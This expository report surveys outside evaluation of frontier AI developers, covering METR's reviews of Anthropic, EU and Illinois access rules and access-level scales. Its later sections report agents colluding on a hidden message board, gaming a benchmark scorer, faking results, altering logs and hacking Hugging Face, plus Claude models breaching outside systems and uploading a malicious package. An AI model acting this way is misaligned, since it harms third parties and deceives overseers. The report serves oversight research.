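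After reading the survey questions, METR found problems that were not visible in the published result. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next danger level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

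Anthropic had also miscounted the participants' answers. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but told METR that one of the five people it followed up with had never directly answered the question. METR removed its objection to the miscount from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

In March, METR had been very unsure whether the follow-ups had pressured staff to change their answers. After seeing the extra material, it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but noted that it had only read summaries.

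METR's broader objection did not depend on confidential material. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but METR argued that AI could speed up progress enormously well before that point. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, the result could be just as dangerous.

METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a key field. In October METR had found the report's evidence sufficient to support its conclusion, but by May it found the evidence inadequate.

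| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reviewed | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| New kinds of access | Checklist answers, one staff interview, unredacted report | Longer written exchange about specific claims | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, internal monitoring results |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Agree | Agree | Agree |
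| Anthropic's evidence | Supports the conclusion | Weak in several places | Inadequate without outside evidence |

Better access is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.6 was much more capable than Opus 4, so Anthropic could no longer simply argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. The May review also covered a different risk. But METR found the miscount and the worst flaws in the survey only because it saw the material behind the published result.

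The May review also showed that a company can avoid the redaction criteria by leaving information out of its report instead of redacting it. The section contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. METR later reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to METR's *Updates*.

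### If the company lies

All of these reviews assume that the company is broadly honest. A developer could give METR false answers, leave out a damaging document or supply a doctored one, and METR has no power to search the company's files. METR's agreement with a risk report means much less if the developer is lying.

METR and Anthropic took several steps in 2025 that would make lying harder. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and could contact them privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. Anthropic had found volunteers through an open call on its internal chat system, and people with something awkward to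 say might not come forward that way.

The answer to the whistleblowing question was weaker evidence because it came from the company. Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. There may have been nothing to report, or employees may not have noticed a problem or wanted to report it. The answer would still matter if an earlier complaint came to light, because Anthropic would have made a false statement to METR.

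Unredacted originals let METR check that Anthropic was not using redactions to hide bad news, but Anthropic wrote the originals too. The internal review is a more useful check because the reviewers know the company far better than METR does, and Anthropic published their criticism alongside its own report. However, the reviewers are still employees, and Anthropic chose the team whose work METR saw. With these measures in place, more people would have to stay silent about a lie, but that would not stop a company determined to deceive.

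Honest mistakes are probably the more common problem, and asking people whether they are telling the truth does little to find them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that followed the corrected answer about Opus 4. The first exposed Opus 4.6's chain of thought (CoT) to the training signal in a small number of episodes near the end of training. The second exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An employee who told an interviewer in good faith that this wasn't happening would have been wrong. OpenAI has disclosed similar accidents in some of its later models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor,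 but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the Opus 4 case, and argues that a simple check would probably have caught the largest error. Someone who knew what to look for could have read 100 random samples of what the training process was scoring. The error affected 8% of samples, so about eight of the 100 would have contained the model's reasoning, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000.

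## Rules and scales for how much information evaluators get (2025–2026)

METR could review internal material only because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share it. During the same period, the European Union and Illinois adopted rules requiring developers to give outsiders some of this information, though the Illinois rule does not apply until 2028. Neither specifies how much information is enough. Researchers have proposed a scale to make that question more precise, and evaluators have drawn up standards for the conditions they work under and report.

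### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

The European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and developers can comply in other ways. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

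A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test its model. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version kept this requirement despite talk of dropping it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions: the developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers could often use the second exemption, since *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified people as small.

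The evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, examine what that means in practice. On time, the Code is fairly specific, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. On information, it lists five items:

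- the model specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave
- the system prompt
- the training data
- test sets
- results of earlier evaluations

A developer has to provide each item only where it is appropriate for the risk and the method. After release, signatories also have to let outside evaluators study the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' chains of thought.

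According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can refer to any of three standards. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce a risk. "The state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" processes go beyond it. Following best practice or the state of the art is not necessarily enough to comply. Evaluators and developers can therefore easily disagree about what is appropriate. For example, an evaluator testing a model's hacking skills might ask for the training data to see whether it contains the test questions, and the developer might reply that its own summary is enough.

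### What developers owe the AI Office

The AI Act also has documentation duties, but these mostly serve the regulator and other companies. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, with protection for trade secrets. The Code comes with a Model Documentation Form for this purpose, linked in Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks and safeguards before release. None of this entitles an external evaluator to see the documents.

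The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers. On that timetable, by December 2026 the Commission had been able for four months to demand information, require access to models and order recalls.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or have third parties do it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) distinguishes these Article 92 evaluations from the ones that Article 55 of the Act requires of developers. The 2026 dispute over access to source code and weights was about the AI Office's evaluations. An evaluator working for a developer cannot compel the developer to share information, but can report that something was withheld or alert the AI Office, which can demand it.

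### Illinois and the other states

Illinois is the only American state that requires leading developers to hire independent auditors. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California and New York have similar laws on safety disclosures but don't require independent auditors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

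The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published under the law. The developer can still impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

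METR saw Anthropic's unredacted reports by agreement, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to unredacted materials. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, so the materials an auditor needs will depend on what the developer promised in it. If the developer promised to test for biological risks, the auditor can reasonably ask for the test records but may struggle to justify a request for the training data.

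Other states have so far focused more on who the evaluators are. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws as of October 2026. California will officially designate "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one, so a designated organisation still needs a developer's invitation. California also requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and Virginia has commissioned a study. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require the largest developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months.

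### Four kinds of information at three levels

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into model access, information about the model, and time. They classify model access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but their definitions differ slightly from those in the 2024 paper on audit access led by Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote this one. Letting evaluators fine-tune a model on their own data counted as white-box access in 2024 but is grey-box access under the new definitions.

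They sort information into four kinds, each with three levels of disclosure. A developer mainly worried about leaks would choose the minimal level, and one that cared most about accurate evaluations would choose the comprehensive level. The table gives examples. "Dual-use" means useful for both harmless and harmful purposes.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
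| Training data | Topics and websites left out; dual-use topics left in | Share of the data that is dual-use; estimates of how much got past the filters | Full breakdown of the data; how the developer selected and filtered it; controlled searches |
| Deployment configuration | System prompt; the tools and permissions the model has | Non-public settings for tools and data sources; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent, including how it filters outside material |
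| Internal evaluations | Statements about the results, such as whether any conflict with the evaluator's | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports; transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards; known weaknesses | Design of the filters and how often they fail | Direct access to the filters; the data used to train refusals; rules on employees' access |

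Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses. At the minimal level, the developer says it excluded virology from the training data. At the substantial level, it also estimates how much virology the filter missed. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator can search the data for a particular virus. The evaluator should still test the model, because Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering can have less effect than the record suggests.

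For internal evaluations, the minimal level of information is much like METR's checklist, and Charnock and colleagues cite one of OpenAI's answers to METR as an example of this level. Such answers can be wrong. Anthropic corrected one of its own only after METR asked for details.

More disclosure also brings more risk. An attacker could use a leaked set of prompts that defeat a safeguard, and a competitor could copy the way a developer selects its data. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with tools that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms.

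### From AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues then combine model access, information and time into three "access levels". Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching safety classifiers on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; more flexible fine-tuning; full access to classifiers |
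| Training data | Topics left out and left in | Nothing | Detailed breakdown; how the developer selected the data |
| Deployment configuration | System prompt; tools and permissions | Tool and sampling settings | Design of the agent software |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards; design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
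| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or when the release depends on the result |

AL1 already gives evaluators far more access than LatchBio had when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. With the classifiers off and a helpful-only version of the model, LatchBio could have checked whether the model had the knowledge without relying on Anthropic's records.

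Charnock and colleagues match each level to one of the Code's standards. They equate AL1 with best practice and consider it the minimum that signatories must provide. They infer part of this. For example, the Code explicitly requires access to versions with fewer safeguards only for monitoring after release, but they argue that evaluators should get the same versions before release because the security risks and costs are probably similar.

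They equate AL2 with the state of the art because developers have provided most of it at some point. For example, OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and output probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government evaluators details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses. They say AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers.

AL3 corresponds to the "more innovative" standard. When the paper came out in January 2026, its authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current practice. The paper's levels are unrelated to the "AI Assurance Levels" in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), whose Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access.

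### Problems with a single level

The short names of the levels are misleading. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as black-box access with "minimal information" and AL2 as grey-box access with "substantial information". But AL1 already includes most of the substantial information about safety mitigations, and AL2 still has only minimal information about training data. Someone who knew only the names would expect AL2 to include an estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filters, but it doesn't.

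AL2 adds nothing on training data because no leading developer appears to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. A scale based on current practice helps show what evaluators can realistically ask for, but it is a poor guide to what they need. If every company withholds the same information, any of them can withhold it and still meet the state of the art. The Code may require more than a list of topics, since it includes training data among the things evaluators should get where appropriate.

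The levels also tie information to model access, although Charnock and colleagues say that neither appears to substitute for the other. Their example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the whole dataset. But an evaluator can make good use of a dataset without seeing inside the model. The agent that Egler and colleagues built to check fine-tuning jobs caught far more attacks with the training data than with queries alone, and did even better when it could use the data to write its own test requests. No level describes that combination, so a developer that opened its training data but allowed only black-box access would reach only AL1, the same as one that shared a list of topics.

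Even AL3 may not let evaluators search the training data, which helped most in earlier work. The comprehensive level for training data includes controlled searches, but the summary of AL3 does not mention them. Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B by searching the data, and a breakdown by category would not have revealed them.

Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix levels and should use the taxonomy as a menu. Separate ratings are much more useful for this than a combined level. "Black-box access, comprehensive training data, three weeks" is only slightly longer than "AL1", and readers can tell from it which questions the evaluator could not have answered.

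The taxonomy also covers only information the developer has. Kalkar and colleagues call this "upstream" information and contrast it with "downstream" information about how people use the system, such as complaints, incident records and cases where staff overruled it. If these records exist, the companies that deploy the model often hold them, but these companies rarely know much about how the developer built it. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it in full or on time, which delayed later audits.

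### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Time is often the tightest limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a week or less. That is too short for AL1, regardless of what else Anthropic gave them. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, which is also less than the Code's 20.

Evaluators who have three weeks or less can usually find only the more obvious problems. They rely on public benchmarks and existing tools because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A low score after a week may mean only that the evaluators didn't have time to get the model to perform at its best.

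Extra information is also less useful in a short evaluation. Suppose an evaluator needs two days to read the developer's internal reports and three days to run a round of tests. In a five-day evaluation, they can read the reports and run one round, but they have no time to follow up on the results. In 20 days, they can run six rounds and use the results of each to plan the next.

How much a short evaluation reduces the value of information depends on the kind of information. An evaluator can read a system prompt or a list of known weaknesses in minutes, and either could save days of guessing. Full transcripts or a searchable dataset take much longer to use. This difference may explain why Charnock and colleagues argue both that detailed information is less valuable in a short evaluation and that richer information can partly make up for the lack of time. A developer could also send documents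 early, since much of the information about training data is available before the final model is.

Longer evaluations require the developer to assign staff to them and may delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, in which case evaluators would have tested a different version from the one people use, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same. A larger team could do more in a week, but it would still have to wait for one round of tests to finish before planning the next.

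### The AEF-1 standard

The Code and the Illinois law set out what developers have to provide. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators need to be able to query the model freely and, ideally, see its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how they present the results.

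Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators access to relevant contextual information: system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. This list is close to the Code's. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has publicly described how it applies the standard in its biosecurity tests. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. Its public reports state which versions it had and for how long, and whether its access was too limited to judge anything important. Developers can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing text materially affects its conclusions.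 The veto that Anthropic held over METR's March 2026 review would be unacceptable by this standard.

Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access it needed were at most partly independent. An evaluation could therefore satisfy AEF-1 even if most of its contributors could not have repeated it.

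Evaluators also can't compel a developer to meet the standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they negotiate access rights before a review starts, so that the developer can't restrict access once it is under way. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose that an independent arbitrator make binding decisions on disputed requests. They borrow the idea partly from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets large online platforms propose alternatives when researchers ask for data.

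They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an accepted result of an evaluation. This would reduce the incentive Cen and Alur identify for developers to withhold anything unfavourable, but only if the finding had consequences. If a developer could publish the finding and release the model anyway, withholding evidence might still be the better choice.

### Audit cards

Readers also need to know what access the evaluators had. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a short, structured summary to accompany an evaluation, much as a model card accompanies a model. It has six parts:

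- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background.
- **What:** what they evaluated and why, and what would make the results out of date.
- **How:** the methods, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** the kind of model access, any safeguards in place, computing power, time and funding.
- **Integrity:** how the developer chose the auditors, and who paid them.
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

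In each part, auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues compared this template with 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each part 0 if it was missing, 1 if the report covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it fully. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports gave some information about access and resources, but none covered them fully. No report explained what would make its results outdated, though a change to the model or its tools could make them outdated within weeks.

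Official guidance did little to encourage better reporting. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources: the AI Act (counted together with a draft of the Code) and an international scientific report on AI safety.

Several of the ten experts the researchers interviewed said that evaluators' need for time often conflicts with companies' wish to release models quickly. Staufer and colleagues argue that until laws set minimum times, evaluators should at least publish how long they had, which would help the field agree on a reasonable standard. The Code gave a figure of 20 business days a few months later.

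An audit card records the conditions of an evaluation, but not whether they were good enough. A report can get full marks for that part by disclosing that evaluators had one day of black-box access and explaining why. Completing the card also takes time that a small team with a one-week deadline may prefer to spend on tests, and readers have no easy way to check that it is accurate. Some details will stay confidential for good reason. The UK AISI describes a compromise from its Canadian counterpart, under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons.

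## Assessing the company and its records around the model (2026)

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly assessed one model at a time, usually around its release. METR's document-based reviews of Anthropic's reports followed the same pattern. But companies use their models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. The danger from internal use depends partly on things that a test of the model can't measure, such as the permissions given to agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), what the monitoring catches and how quickly staff respond.

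In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate framework, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. In 2026 it began assessing whole companies. Outsiders also started using companies' internal records to investigate incidents in which agents had attacked real targets.

### The Frontier Risk Report

On May 19, 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also gave it nonpublic information about how they used, monitored and controlled those models.

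METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would with a suspect.

| | Question | Evidence from the companies | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents carry out? | How staff use agents internally | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public information about real-world performance |
| Motive | Would they try? | Incidents reported privately to METR, the incentives that training creates, the companies' own experiments | Published incidents, cheating in METR's tests |
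| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed? | Model architecture, monitoring systems, statements about how the companies trained the models' reasoning | Tests of models without written reasoning, experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be |

In assessing agents' means, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

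To assess motive, METR rated known incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and one for what it had done to avoid detection. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, counts 44 incidents in the report. These incidents mattered a good deal because METR put little weight on artificial tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

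The most important evidence on opportunity was information about the models' architecture. METR concluded from it that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work. An outsider with only query access could have tested for unwritten reasoning on particular tasks but could not have ruled it out in general. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but this doesn't cover accidents like Anthropic's, which exposed some chains of thought to the training signal.

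The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. METR found weaknesses in them, some through a researcher who spent three weeks working inside Anthropic. METR still thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to exploit these weaknesses.

METR concluded from the three parts together that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

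### What the companies let METR publish

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which nonpublic evidence could appear in the public report. They had no other editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes the public report as an industry-wide summary of more than 300 pages.

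Under this arrangement, a company could not make METR soften a finding, but it could keep the evidence for that finding out of the public report, which makes the finding harder for readers to check. The arrangement also gives companies a reason to take part, because they can tell METR about an embarrassing incident without having to make it public.

METR says its broad, deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of a single model at release. METR has since listed Amazon as another partner in these pilots.

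The report's use of "noteworthy absences of evidence" deserves some caution. METR took the lack of certain incidents as a sign that agents couldn't or wouldn't cause them, which works only if somebody would have noticed such incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test at Anthropic. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, so METR's list in May could not have included it. The incident probably would not have changed METR's view of motive, since METR already thought that agents overreached on hard tasks, but it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for seven months at a company taking part in the assessment.

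### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working as a METR contractor, spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report. The investigation was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments after the first datasets proved too limited.

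Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises the terms and the findings. The agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. It left out several other questions:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems
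- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13, including the agents' raw chains of thought. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could have seen what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the transcripts also showed where the idea came from and what reasons the agents gave.

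On July 8, an agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on a shared internal system. Agents are supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but more than 50 of them posted on the board within hours. Together they soon found a way to work out the flag for any ExploitGym task.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and later devised an attack. About 700 agents joined in, most often because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

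The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had put the number of attacking agents at one or two, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

The incident is a strong argument for assessing companies as well as models. The main source of the activity was an internal model. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release in June, accounted for only about 5%. An evaluator who only looked at models due for release would have had no reason to examine the internal one. A test of a single agent would also have missed the collaboration, which depended on many agents having access to the same system.

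### How far to trust the transcripts

The agents had tried to tamper with the evidence, so investigators could not simply assume, as they usually do, that a transcript was a plain record of what happened. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false results that agents had deliberately produced. The false results that Greenblatt and his colleagues saw were simple tests and easy to spot. Agents also altered some activity logs, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators found no successful changes to the records they used.

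The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, an investigation based on internal records now has to establish whether the agents it examines could have changed those records. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security.

Three people could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they had AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, which made it an awkward choice. In one case METR describes, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The model that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan.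 METR had no specific evidence that either model had played down the problem on purpose.

METR estimated that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of model output at list prices, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI paid for this, and METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy. An outside group without free use of a developer's models would struggle to afford a similar investigation.

The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and restricted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack, but couldn't test whether the model would still have joined under different circumstances. A stated reason is weaker evidence than an experiment, especially when the model may be justifying something it would have done anyway.

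The limited period also left out events before and after it. OpenAI said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not investigate either, so their findings can't explain how agents began using the boards. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they hadn't seen before it came out.

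### Searching 481 million transcripts

The Hugging Face investigators knew an attack had happened and which week to look at. Anthropic had a harder problem that summer because it wanted to find out whether its models had attacked anyone without the company noticing.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It notified the affected organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on July 27, and published an account on July 30. In each test, the model was supposed to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

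Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so for the first search it had AI agents go through about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. On September 9, Anthropic explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while compiling records for METR, and found the fourth incident among them, the January one involving Opus 4.6.

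METR hadn't asked about that incident, because nobody knew about it. But an outside investigator needs complete records, so someone has to work out what to include. Anthropic had based its first search on its own assumption about which tests could have reached the internet, and preparing the records exposed a mistake in that assumption. An outsider who received only the original 141,000 transcripts could have read them all and still missed the incident.

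Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from the team that tests its models for severe risks, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, records of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results) and logs from helper agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9% of the total.
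2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for incidents.

The first stage was necessary because reading every transcript closely would have been far too expensive. The Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, 481 million transcripts would cost about $150 billion, though most of Anthropic's were probably much shorter.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents is a small test. If the search had a 47% chance of finding each serious incident, independently of the others, it would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search works.

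The result also depends on the first stage, because Claude saw only the transcripts that stage flagged. The search was for incidents in which a model reached the internet, so it might have missed a model that misused Anthropic's own systems without going online.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. These terms are broader than OpenAI's because METR can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

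### A corrected explanation

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures. The models kept writing in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took them to believe it. By September, it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic acknowledged that the models' statements had not been enough to justify such confidence in its July explanation.

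The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped.

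Anthropic also showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the earlier part of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake.

None of this was visible in the transcript alone. The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts but not the main model. Their account of the agents' motives relies heavily on what the models wrote, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's July explanation.

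### Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident during its own tests. In this case the evaluator held the records, and the developer needed access to them.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, with seven models, of a hacking exercise in which an agent has to break into a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off to see what the models could do at their best. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and reviewed the records.

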